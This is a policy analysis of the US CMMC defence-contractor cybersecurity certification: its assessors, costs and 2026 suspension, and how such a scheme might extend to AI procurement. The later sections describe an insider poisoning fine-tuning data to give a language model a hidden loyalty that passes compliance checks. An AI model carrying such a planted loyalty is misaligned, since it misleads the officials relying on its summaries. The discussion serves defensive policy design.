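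The rules for individual assessors are stricter. eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* requires a certified assessor to have at least three years of experience in cybersecurity, one year in assessment or audit, and a recognised professional qualification. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management, three in assessment or audit, and a more advanced qualification. Certification lasts three years. Each team has a lead and at least one other certified assessor, and a certified assessor outside the team must review the quality of its work. Assessors can use software to help them, but The Cyber AB holds that an AI tool may not be the sole authority for a certificate and that a competent person must remain responsible.

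The main conflict-of-interest rule, in eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, bars people and firms in the CMMC system from assessing a company if they helped it prepare for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years. They must also avoid and disclose any other conflict. Directors and staff who leave The Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year.

These rules respond to conflicts of interest in the accreditation body. Nextgov's *DOD’s Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that some of the body's members owned consulting firms. The body also depended on fees from the would-be assessors it had to approve, and it charged consultants for the right to market themselves with the CMMC logo. The Defense Department now approves the body's conflict-of-interest policies, and the body must show the department its plans for raising revenue. But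 the department still pays the body nothing under the contract, so the body has to find its income elsewhere.

The three-year bar applies to each company separately, so a C3PAO can advise one contractor and assess another. The eCFR allows certified professionals, the grade below certified assessors, to advise clients and also to join assessment teams, although a certified assessor must make the final decisions. The bar covers only past advice, so a firm faces no waiting period before selling advice to a company it has just certified, although the general duty to avoid conflicts might prevent such a sale.

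A company that disagrees with a finding can appeal to the C3PAO, where the quality reviewer manages the case. Either side can then take the dispute to The Cyber AB, whose decision is final, subject to the programme office's general power of review. These appeals will mostly correct assessors who were too strict, because neither a company that passed when it should have failed nor its C3PAO has a reason to complain.

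When assessors are too lenient, the error comes to light only if someone else raises it. The programme office can investigate a certified company after a report from The Cyber AB, a C3PAO or anyone who knows about the company's security, such as an employee who saw colleagues mislead the assessors. It can send in DIBCAC, whose findings override the certificate. Without a report or some other warning sign, the regulation does not require anyone to re-examine a certificate before it expires.

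### How Level 3 differs

At Level 3 the company does not choose its assessor. It emails a request to DIBCAC, which checks that the company already has a final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO covering the same systems, with no open items. Government assessors then examine the 24 additional requirements, each worth 1 point, so the 80 per cent floor is 20 points. Seven requirements must be met whatever the score, including a security operations centre, an incident response team and a supply chain risk plan.

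DIBCAC also assesses more of the equipment. Office laptops that a C3PAO might not have checked at Level 2 count as CUI assets at Level 3. The milling machine has to meet the additional requirements, if necessary with the help of another device placed in front of it. DIBCAC also makes limited checks of the Level 2 requirements, and if it finds one unmet, it can pause or end the assessment.

Those limited checks are the closest thing in CMMC to routine government testing of a C3PAO's work. When a C3PAO certifies a company that plans to seek Level 3, it knows that DIBCAC may soon examine the same systems. But most companies that need a Level 2 certificate will never apply for Level 3, and a C3PAO can usually tell which companies will.

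One weakness of government assessment is that no outside body decides appeals. A company can appeal a Level 3 result within 21 days, but the appeal goes to a quality review team inside DIBCAC, the government body that carried out the assessment.

### When the contractor chooses and pays

The Cyber AB has seen first-hand why outside assessment helps. It had to meet the 110 requirements itself, and in August 2026 it told the Defense Department that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and DIBCAC's later assessment. It blamed a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a gap to their managers may be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessment for its existence and could be expected to praise it, but the admission is credible because it reflects badly on the organisation.

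Hiring an outside firm reduces that conflict but creates another. The contractor picks a C3PAO from an online marketplace and negotiates a private contract with it, and the government has no say in the choice. A C3PAO known for failing its clients might lose business to one known for leniency. An assessor could be lenient without lying, for example by accepting a thin document as sufficient evidence or choosing not to ask about the laptops.

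The best evidence on how much this can distort results comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different arrangement and left the other 240 under the existing system.

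Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant. Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more the closer their readings were to the engineers'.

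Under the existing system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives, rather than a lack of skill, seem to explain most of the false readings.

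The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one helped most. Its findings about chimneys in Gujarat also may not apply to computer networks in the United States. Auditors in Gujarat often charged less than proper measurements would have cost, which practically guaranteed poor work. C3PAOs, by contrast, face background checks, must submit detailed results to a government database, and risk losing a costly authorization. They also have less need to please their customers while assessors are scarce, though that protection would weaken as more firms entered the market.

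CMMC may be more vulnerable than Gujarat's pollution audits in one respect. An auditor who records a false smoke reading knows it is false, and another engineer can show that it is. Whether a company's incident response plan is adequate is partly a matter of judgment, so a lenient assessor can stay within the rules and a re-check may not settle who was right. No published study appears to have had independent assessors repeat a sample of C3PAOs' work, so nobody outside the programme can say whether its certificates are as inflated as Gujarat's audits were.

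CMMC uses none of the changes that the researchers tested for an ordinary Level 2 certificate, but the department could introduce them and still use private assessors. Contractors could pay a standard fee into a fund, and The Cyber AB or the department could use it to pay C3PAOs assigned by lot. Contractors could reasonably object that a firm that knows aircraft factories may assess one faster and better than a firm that doesn't, and that a fixed fee would remove price competition in a programme that small companies already find expensive. Limiting the lottery to firms with suitable experience would address the objection about expertise better than the one about price.

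Random re-checks would be easier to add, because contractors could still choose their own assessors. The department's estimate of how many organisations need an outside assessment works out at roughly 2,800 assessments a year. Re-checking one in 20 would mean about 140 visits a year, a heavy load for DIBCAC, which had examined only a few hundred organisations by 2024. But the engineers in Gujarat repeated only selected measurements, and DIBCAC could similarly spend a day or two testing a dozen requirements that a C3PAO had marked as met, then publish how often it disagreed. C3PAOs would not know in advance which certificates DIBCAC would pick, so even a small sample could make them more careful with all of them.

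### What makes an outside assessment possible

Four features of CMMC let an outsider reach a judgment others can rely on. Anyone extending the method to a new subject would need to reproduce them.

- *A written standard.* The 320 objectives give two assessors who have never met a good chance of reaching the same finding. They also tell a company what it must do to pass. Even so, The Cyber AB found the standard unclear about how much detail documents should contain, which encouraged companies to write far more than they needed.

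- *Controls that an outsider can observe.* An assessor can watch someone log in, read a log or inspect a locked door. It is harder to observe whether all these measures together would stop a capable attacker, and a Level 2 assessment does not try to find out by staging an attack. The Cyber AB has proposed adding tests in which hired specialists attempt to break in.

- *A bounded scope.* The company can list its equipment and draw a line around it, so the assessors know when they have finished. The result applies to that equipment at that time. As The Cyber AB pointed out, having to repeat the whole assessment after a significant change to the network can discourage a company from making improvements.

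- *Trained people with no stake in the result.* Assessors need enough experience to recognise a poor answer and enough independence to write it down. CMMC goes to considerable lengths to secure the experience. At Level 2 it does much less to secure the independence, because an assessor's next contract may depend on a customer's goodwill.

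## How CMMC has worked in practice

The Defense Department suspended mandatory outside assessment four months before it was due to begin, so the full scheme has never operated, but parts of it have. Since 2020, contractors have scored their own systems and posted the results in SPRS, the department's supplier risk database. Outside assessors (C3PAOs) issued more than 1,600 new Level 2 certificates between November 2025 and June 2026, many of them presumably to companies preparing for the deadline.

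### How accurate contractors' own scores are

After its 2019 audit of nine contractors, the Inspector General's office reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten violated the NIST standards, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. If those ten had been a random sample of the industry, we could be fairly confident that at least three-quarters of contractors fell short. But all ten did research, so they may differ from machine shops or shipyards. Missing even one of the 110 requirements also counts as a violation, so the result shows that gaps were common but not how serious they were.

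Neither audit measured whether contractors reported their gaps honestly. A company that has a poorly secured network and reports a low score has assessed itself accurately. To test a score's accuracy, someone has to score the company again and compare the two results. DIBCAC is well placed to do this because it can look up a contractor's reported score before an examination, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison. Most public comparisons come from lawsuits.

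In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, posted a score of 104 out of 110 in the SPRS database. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was minus 142, which meant it had lost 252 of a possible 313 points for unmet requirements, rather than 6. According to the Justice Department, the company left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. SPRS would still accept an affirmation of a false score today.

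Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions MORSECORP alongside Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which paid $875,000. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had posted a score of 98 for a fictitious campus-wide system rather than for any system that handled defence information. A C3PAO should catch that kind of error when it checks the scope of the assessment.

The settlements have continued since the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) describes two from November 2026, totalling $18 million. ILC Dover and its sister company settled for $13 million, the largest publicly announced sum in a cybersecurity case under the Act. Their former director of cybersecurity had accused them of, among other things, failing to carry out mandatory self-assessments and to ensure that their cloud providers were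 secure. Johnson Controls, which had contracts with NASA and three government departments, paid $5 million after two whistleblowers sued separately.

These cases cannot show how common false scores are. Each became public because somebody complained and the government thought the complaint worth pursuing, so the cases leave out accurate scores and any false scores that nobody complained about. A settlement is also not a court finding that a company lied. The cases do establish that a reported score can be wrong by more than 200 points and stay in the database for over two years. All four began with whistleblowers rather than a routine government check.

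The cases are even less informative about the yearly affirmation, because MORSECORP and Georgia Tech posted their scores years before CMMC required a senior official to affirm them. Officials may have become more careful since, although contractors surveyed in 2026 still doubted their own scores. Before the present rule took effect, MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, told the department that independent audits were "a fundamental necessity", citing the number and nature of intrusions since 2017. Intrusions are weak evidence for this, since a skilled attacker can break into a company that meets all 110 requirements. The case for outside assessment therefore rests on a few bad examples and on contractors' obvious incentive to score themselves generously. These are sufficient reason to check the scores, but they do not show how many errors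 the checks would find.

### What certification costs

Public estimates of the cost of CMMC run from about $4,000 to almost $600,000, largely because they measure different things. GAO cites a Defense Department range of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment. In a news release on the day of the suspension, the federal Small Business Administration put the total cost for a small firm that needs an outside assessment at up to about $593,800 (SBA, 2026). MeriTalk reported that Lyndon Lattie, the head of a five-person company called SmartCert, described a quote of just under $200,000 at a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026.

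| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 | Defense Department | A Level 1 self-assessment and affirmation at a larger company |
| $104,670 (small company) to $117,768 (larger company) | Defense Department | A C3PAO assessment, the company's preparation for it and three years of affirmations, but none of the security measures |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to SmartCert | Preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass |
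| Up to about $388,600 | SBA | All compliance costs for a small firm that may assess itself |
| Up to about $593,800 | SBA | All compliance costs for a small firm that needs an outside assessment |

According to CSIS, the department expected a small company to spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment and affirmation, of which only about $31,000 would go to the C3PAO conducting the assessment. The rest would cover the company's own work in gathering documents, preparing staff and taking part. The department left out the cost of new equipment, security staff and repairs because contractors handling CUI have had to meet the underlying requirements since 2017. This is reasonable for companies that complied, but those that did not, and those bidding for their first defence contract, now face all these costs at once.

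The SBA's two figures differ by about $205,000, or roughly a third of the larger one. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) point out in *Rulemaking by Memo*, their critique of the suspension, that a small firm owes most of the other two-thirds whether or not an assessor visits. Suspending Phase 2 therefore saved firms about a third of the total and left the government unable to confirm that they had spent the rest. Even the $205,000 looks high beside the Defense Department's estimates, which put a Level 2 self-assessment at about $37,000 for a small company and an outside assessment at roughly $67,000 more, a third of the difference between the SBA's figures.

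MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited $593,800 "per certification" when it announced the pause. A reader could easily mistake that figure for the price of a certificate.

Small firms still have a legitimate grievance. A company that sells to the government at a fixed price has to recover the cost of compliance through future bids, and it may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it wins any work. For a five-person firm, the quote Lattie described comes to almost $40,000 per person. CSIS notes that these upfront costs give an advantage to established contractors with compliant networks. Prime contractors have made matters worse by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not currently involve CUI, in case it does later.

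The government could have paid some of the cost of CMMC. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that firms can use for it, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans. A provision proposed for the fiscal 2027 defence policy law would create a $50 million grant programme, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026). That would pay for fewer than 500 outside assessments at the department's estimated cost for a small company.

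### Whether there were enough assessors

In December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorised 92 C3PAOs, and the programme had 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. Another 14 firms had passed their DIBCAC assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for that assessment, GAO found. By the programme rule's estimate, about 76,000 companies would need an outside assessment, Pillsbury reports. That total is much higher than the department's estimate of 8,350 medium and large organisations because it includes small companies.

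Assessing 76,000 companies every three years would require more than 25,000 assessments a year. Each of the 92 assessment firms would have to complete about 275, and each lead assessor would have to finish one roughly every three working days. If the government checked the assessors' work by repeating one assessment in 20, it would have to make almost 1,300 visits a year, compared with about 140 if only the larger organisations needed certificates.

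In its March 2026 review, GAO found that the department had planned for most things except trouble outside its control. The department's plans met six of the seven elements that GAO looks for in a strategy. They only partly met the seventh, which concerns outside factors that could defeat the programme. GAO named three:

- Private firms might not train enough assessors.
- Small companies might leave defence work rather than pay.
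- The standard itself might change. NIST issued a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second, and updating the training and exams could take a year.

Officials told GAO they had not documented these risks because the risks were beyond the department's control, and that they had not known they needed to document them. If assessors ran short, senior officials could waive the requirement. GAO objected that waivers would not address the shortage and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to assess the risks and plan for them, and four months later it suspended the requirement altogether.

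The shortage of CMMC assessors may have been overstated. In May 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the programme needed thousands of assessors instead of about 100. The department also cited roughly 100 assessors for roughly 100,000 companies. These figures seem to count each assessment firm as one person.

McLaughlin and Rishikof argue from The Cyber AB's monthly figures that assessors had time to spare. The monthly number of new Level 2 certificates rose from 123 in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026. They calculate that assessors working at half capacity could have issued about 2,939 certificates over those months, compared with the 1,666 they did issue. Progress was also well ahead of the department's forecast of about 500 certified companies in the first year.

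Their figures show that a shortage of assessors was not holding companies back in the spring of 2026, but not that there were enough assessors for the demand to come. At the June rate, certifying 76,000 companies would take more than 22 years. McLaughlin and Rishikof estimate that assessors working at full capacity could by then have issued a little over 800 certificates a month. Even at that rate, the job would take almost eight years, by which time the earliest certificates would have expired twice. However, Phase 2 did not require every company to have a certificate on its first day, and a firm deadline would have given more assessors a reason to enter the business. By removing the deadline, the department weakened the main incentive to build the capacity it said was missing.

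### What the department suspended and what it kept

Two officials halted the move to outside assessment on 13 July 2026. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed Memorandum 26-P-1023, titled "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion" (Holland & Knight, 2026), which stopped the transition to Phase 2 and began a 60-day review (Byte Back, 2026). Davies wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince). Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, signed a companion memorandum on how to carry out the suspension. He tied it to a wider plan to cut regulation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026).

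National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for C3PAO and DIBCAC assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable. They were to change existing contracts at the next administrative modification or before exercising an option.

The 110 requirements, the duty to report cyber incidents and everything that relied on the contractor's own statements stayed in force. The government can still examine selected companies itself, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

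On 3 September John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, made the pause binding with a class deviation, which lets contracting officers depart from the acquisition rules across a group of contracts. The deviation required them to remove the requirements for third-party assessments but keep the basic security obligations, according to MeriTalk.

The department did all this without amending either of the two CMMC rules, which it had adopted after public comment. McLaughlin and Rishikof concede that the department could probably delay a phase, because the programme rule gives officials some discretion over its schedule. They doubt that it could remove requirements from existing contracts without another round of public comment. They also object that Davies barred all waivers during the review, although the rule lets senior acquisition officials decide on waivers case by case.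 Their argument concerns the July memoranda. The September instruction may give the contract changes a firmer legal basis, but it did not change the programme rule.

### What contractors told the task force

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and asked industry for comments by 14 August. The topics included "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities" (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026), so the department was already considering how to rely more on contractors' own statements. It received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, and more than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country.

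According to Harper, Davies reported in September that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. The respondents chose to write in, and companies facing a large bill had more reason to do so than companies that were already certified. Those who wanted "some level of reform" may also have wanted to keep outside assessment.

A closer reading of the comments made the department's case look weaker. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises an investigation by Federal News Network, a news outlet for government employees and contractors. The investigation drew on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some objected to the price of outside assessments, but many of the costs they described came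 from the security requirements, which the pause left in place.

The uncertainty about information starts with government officials, who mark CUI inconsistently. In MeriTalk's account of the November hearing, Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia precision manufacturer Win-Tech, explained that the company sends parts to specialist suppliers for work such as heat treatment. The suppliers need the engineering drawings, which would be useless without the sensitive details. If the government marks a whole drawing as CUI, a small heat-treatment shop needs the same security as a much larger manufacturer. A wrong or careless marking therefore raises costs at every company that receives the drawing.

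The review was due to produce a report by late September, and Davies hoped to publish it soon afterwards, according to Edwards (2026), in *Kirsten Davies*. What has emerged of its contents comes mainly from the press and from testimony. On 27 October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists some of them:

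- more consistent guidance for assessors
- better marking of CUI and clearer rules on which systems need protection
- credit for work done under other cybersecurity schemes
- new timetables for closing certain gaps
- a move to the third revision of the NIST standard
- possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2

The department had not approved these options. At the November hearing, Lattie testified that the task force saw clearer marking of CUI as the most promising way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. If he described its view correctly, the task force attributed much of the burden to the government's own paperwork. Better marking would also ease the shortage of assessors, because fewer companies would need an assessor.

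### Who welcomed the pause and who opposed it

Supporters of the pause mainly cited cost. Kelly Loeffler, who heads the SBA, called the programme an "untenable barrier" for small firms, and Duffey spoke of "paralyzing costs", as CSIS notes. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026) quotes Davies as blaming costs, a shortage of assessors and complicated timetables for driving small and innovative companies out of defence work. If she is right, the military could lose a supplier it cannot easily replace because of strict certification. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

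Davies also argued that an assessor checks a company at one point in time while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack. Both are fair criticisms of a three-yearly assessment, but they apply at least as strongly to the three-yearly self-assessment that the department kept. They support checking more often or checking other things, and it is hard to see how they support checking less.

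Opponents argued that the department had gone back to a method it already knew to be unreliable. McLaughlin and Rishikof observe that the two memoranda discuss barriers and red tape but never mention China, Russia or espionage, the dangers that led to CMMC. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. When C3PAOs asked Davies how anyone would now prove that contractors followed the rules, she acknowledged that the department still had to answer that question. The Cyber AB defended its model as "the converse of bureaucracy" because private firms run it, but agreed that the programme should cut needless cost and inconsistency. The assessors and their accreditation body were also defending their own income, as were small contractors.

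Some commentators took neither side. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) accepts that contractors and assessors were unevenly prepared, but adds that "the threat environment did not pause". MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* (2026) reports that specialists disagreed over whether to adjust the third-party assessments or to completely change how the government measures security.

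Prime contractors have kept some of the outside checking going. Redspin, a firm that sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defence contractors in the summer of 2026 and found that 78.2 per cent were already certified or still working towards it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin has an interest in these results, and the published percentages could come from as few as 64 companies. Still, prime contractors have reason to want their subcontractors certified, because a careless subcontractor can expose them to a breach or a lawsuit.

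Canada is building a very similar scheme. Like CMMC, it has three levels: self-assessment, assessment by an accredited outside assessor, and assessment by the defence ministry, with a yearly affirmation at the upper two. The outside assessments should begin appearing in selected contracts in spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). That may provide the first evidence of how such a scheme works when a government carries it out.

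### Why the signature outlasted the outside check

Self-assessment and affirmation survived partly because they are cheap to run. The government needs a database and a form, which can cover 76,000 companies as easily as 760. Outside assessment needs trained assessors, and each company that hires them has to pay them. Its benefits are much harder to see than its costs, because nobody can identify the thefts it prevented. When small firms complained, the department could relieve them quickly by dropping the outside assessment, whereas dropping any of the 110 requirements would have openly lowered the standard.

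Cost and capacity do not explain everything the department suspended. It also stopped requiring Level 3 assessments, which government staff carry out for a small number of companies, and left those companies to assess themselves. Level 3 depends on a C3PAO's certificate, but the department could have made an exception for so few companies.

No one justified the pause with evidence that C3PAOs had reached wrong conclusions. The department gave up the part of the scheme most likely to detect a false affirmation before anyone had measured how well that part worked. It now relies more heavily on the False Claims Act, and therefore on employees willing to report their employers.

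### Whether AI developers would face the same problems

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they could easily afford the cost that made Phase 2 fail. The Defense Department estimated that cost at $117,768 for a larger company. Even if assessing how a model was trained cost a hundred times as much, about $12 million, a company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford it. AI developers also wouldn't need tens of thousands of assessments, though the people to do them might be harder to find. CMMC's assessors learned to examine networks, and many of those who understand how to train a large model already work for the developers.

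A scheme for AI could still face the problem of small firms. Many companies take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it for a particular customer, and Lamerton and Roger demonstrated that a person can plant a narrow loyalty at that stage. A scheme that covered only the original developers would miss such changes. Extending it to everyone who adapts a model for the department would bring in many small firms, with the same complaints about cost and probably the same support in Congress.

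The trouble with CUI might be easier to avoid in certifying AI training. It arises because officials send contractors information without making clear what needs protection. An AI developer mostly chooses its own training data and writes its own code, and a contract can name the exact version of the model that the government is buying. But somebody would still have to decide how far back the assessment reaches, for example whether it includes an earlier model that generated some of the training data. If the rules left that vague, a cautious developer might include far too much, as prime contractors did with Level 2, and a dishonest one could leave out something important.

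The argument about speed would be harder to answer than the argument about cost. Davies stopped Phase 2 because she wanted more suppliers quickly, and officials who want the latest AI model will feel the same impatience. The department can refuse to buy brackets from one machine shop and go to another, but if one of three or four leading AI developers failed an assessment, officials would be under heavy pressure to grant a waiver. Two officials were also able to remove CMMC's outside check in a day, without changing the regulation. Small contractors had to lobby for months to get that result, but a few large AI developers could take the same request straight to the officials.

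## What would be certified: the company's network, the training process or the model

A CMMC certificate covers the computer systems on which a contractor keeps the government's information, not the products the contractor sells. A machine shop with a perfect score of 110 can still ship brackets that crack, and the Defense Department relies on separate inspections to catch them. Those inspections work well because an inspector can measure a bracket or bend it until it breaks. Nobody has a comparable inspection for a hidden loyalty in an AI model, so a buyer may be tempted to treat a certificate for the developer's network as evidence about the model.

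### How a compliant company could ship an altered model

Suppose the department buys a language model to draft intelligence summaries. The supplier takes a general-purpose model that another company trained and adapts it using 20,000 reports, each paired with a summary that an experienced analyst wrote. The reports are sensitive but unclassified, so they count as CUI, and the supplier meets all 110 requirements for protecting them.

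One of the supplier's engineers has permission to edit the training examples because correcting them is her job. She rewrites a few hundred summaries to soften or omit anything damaging to a particular official, and the model learns to do the same.

An assessor would find nothing wrong. The engineer passed her background screening and logged in with a second proof of identity on an encrypted, fully patched computer. The system recorded the edits under her name, as it should, and they look like routine corrections. No CUI left the company. A senior official could truthfully affirm that the company met every CMMC requirement.

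Some of the 110 requirements concern insiders. A company must train its staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, give each person no more access than the job requires, and divide duties to limit the harm one person can do. It must also review and approve changes to its systems. But a change to a system usually means new software or a different firewall setting, not an edit to the training data, and the company decides which duties to divide. A supplier that had a second person approve every edit to the training data would get the same score as one that did not.

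The standard has this gap because data poisoning is an attack on integrity, and NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of CUI. NIST drew the requirements from a larger catalogue for federal systems and left out controls that mainly protect integrity, such as tools for detecting unauthorized changes to software and data.

Level 3 comes a little closer because it requires companies to verify the integrity of critical software, for example with a digital signature. But a signature shows only that a file has not changed since it was signed. NIST's companion standard, SP 800-172, also has a requirement that two people authorize critical or sensitive operations. If that had applied to training data, the engineer might have needed an accomplice, but the department did not choose the requirement as one of the 24 for Level 3.

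CMMC offers some protection against outsiders. Someone who wants to break into the supplier's network and poison the examples must get past the same defences as a spy who wants to copy them. But CMMC requires those defences only around systems that handle CUI. The company that trained the general-purpose model probably used no CUI, so CMMC would not cover its systems, even though someone there could have planted a loyalty that survived when the supplier adapted the model.

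### Models sold off the shelf

CMMC exempts off-the-shelf items, which federal purchasing rules define as commercial products that a company sells in substantial quantities to the public and offers to the government unmodified. The exemption makes sense for a scheme that protects information, since a company that sells the army the same office chairs it sells to everyone else has no need to see CUI.

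For an AI model, the effect depends on how the company sells it:

- *A standard model that the department downloads and runs on its own computers.* This could well qualify as off the shelf, and CMMC would then ask nothing of the developer.
- *A model that a supplier adapts for the department.* The modification takes it outside the exemption. CMMC applies if the supplier handles protected information, but only to the systems involved.
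- *A standard model that the department uses over the internet.* This is arguably a service, whereas the definition of off-the-shelf items covers products. Separate rules govern the security of cloud services that the department buys, and they too concern the protection of systems and data more than the way a model was trained.

The exemption therefore tends to excuse developers of general-purpose models from certification, even though many other products are built on their models. A loyalty planted in such a model could spread much further than one planted by a supplier's engineer.

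Selling a model widely offers some protection, because thousands of customers and independent researchers use a popular model and may notice odd behaviour. If the model can be downloaded, the department can also compare its copy with everyone else's, which would reveal a special version made for the government. Neither safeguard would do much against a loyalty that appeared only in government work, because the public would have the same file but would rarely give it the inputs that triggered the loyalty.

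### Three kinds of claim about the same model

A supplier could make three kinds of claim about the summary-writing model. A process claim is about how the company ran the training, including who could alter the data and whether changes were logged. A record claim is that a given model resulted from a particular set of data, code and training steps. A behaviour claim is about what the finished model does or does not do.

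| Claim | What the supplier might state | How it could be true of a disloyal model |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Only eight employees could edit the examples, and a second person approved every edit | Two of the eight worked together, or the general-purpose model was already disloyal |
| Record | The delivered file came from a named general-purpose model, these 20,000 examples and this version of the code | The 20,000 examples include the doctored summaries |
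| Behaviour | The model has no hidden loyalty | It could not be |

The department ultimately cares about behaviour, and only the behaviour claim rules out a loyalty. But the supplier may have no way of knowing whether that claim is true, while it can usually find out who had access to its data. Process and record claims are useful because they narrow the search. If only eight people could edit the examples, investigators can limit their search to those eight. If the supplier can show exactly which examples it used, a reviewer can check a finite list for signs of poisoning instead of trying an endless variety of inputs.

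Record claims also become more valuable over time. Suppose an analyst notices after two years that the summaries always treat one official leniently. Investigators can use a complete record to find the doctored examples and trace them to the engineer, but without one they may never learn whether anyone did it deliberately. An engineer who knows that the company keeps such records also has more reason to fear being caught. But the records are only as trustworthy as the controls on who can change them, so a record claim depends on a process claim about the records.

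A false claim about the training process is weak evidence that the model is disloyal. The supplier may, for example, have kept no logs because it was disorganised.

The behaviour claim is hard to word. Suppose nobody doctored the summaries, but the analysts who wrote them worked for an official who disliked bad news. The model might still learn to protect that official and behave much like the engineer's model. Yet the claim that it has no hidden loyalty would be true, because a hidden loyalty is one that somebody planted. A department that wanted protection from both problems would need a claim about the summaries themselves, for example that they report misconduct in the same way regardless of who is responsible.

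CMMC consists mostly of claims about the processes a company follows to secure its network. The easiest way to extend it to AI would be to write similar claims about the processes used to train models, and Congress has ordered something close to that.

### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the framework must cover, among other things:

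- insider threats and other risks posed to and by the department's own workforce
- supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning
- adversarial tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
- continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents

The section defines the technology broadly, to include the model's parameters, the source code, the training data, the methods used to develop the model, and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. A framework that covered all of these would extend well beyond the places where a contractor stores CUI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argues that it closes a dangerous gap by covering supply chains and hardware as well as software.

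In its list of risks, Congress mentions insiders only in connection with the department's workforce, but the engineer in the example works for a supplier. The department could still address people like her under data poisoning or tampering, and the list is a minimum because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security. But officials who wanted light rules could concentrate on hackers and foreign suppliers and still mention every item on the list.

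It is also uncertain which companies the rules would bind. They apply to a company that has a contract with the department "under which" it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. A developer that finished its model before selling the department a licence could argue that it develops nothing under the contract. One that sells only through another supplier may have no contract with the department. The section does not mention off-the-shelf products, and another procurement statute generally exempts them from new contract requirements unless Congress or the department decides otherwise. Unless the contract rules settle these points, developers of general-purpose models might again avoid the requirements.

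Congress required the framework, "to the maximum extent feasible", to extend existing frameworks, including CMMC, and to draw on documents such as NIST's 800 series, which includes SP 800-171. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. These are the systems the government uses for intelligence, military command and similar work. The department must then amend its contract rules, or do something similar, to make contractors follow the framework.

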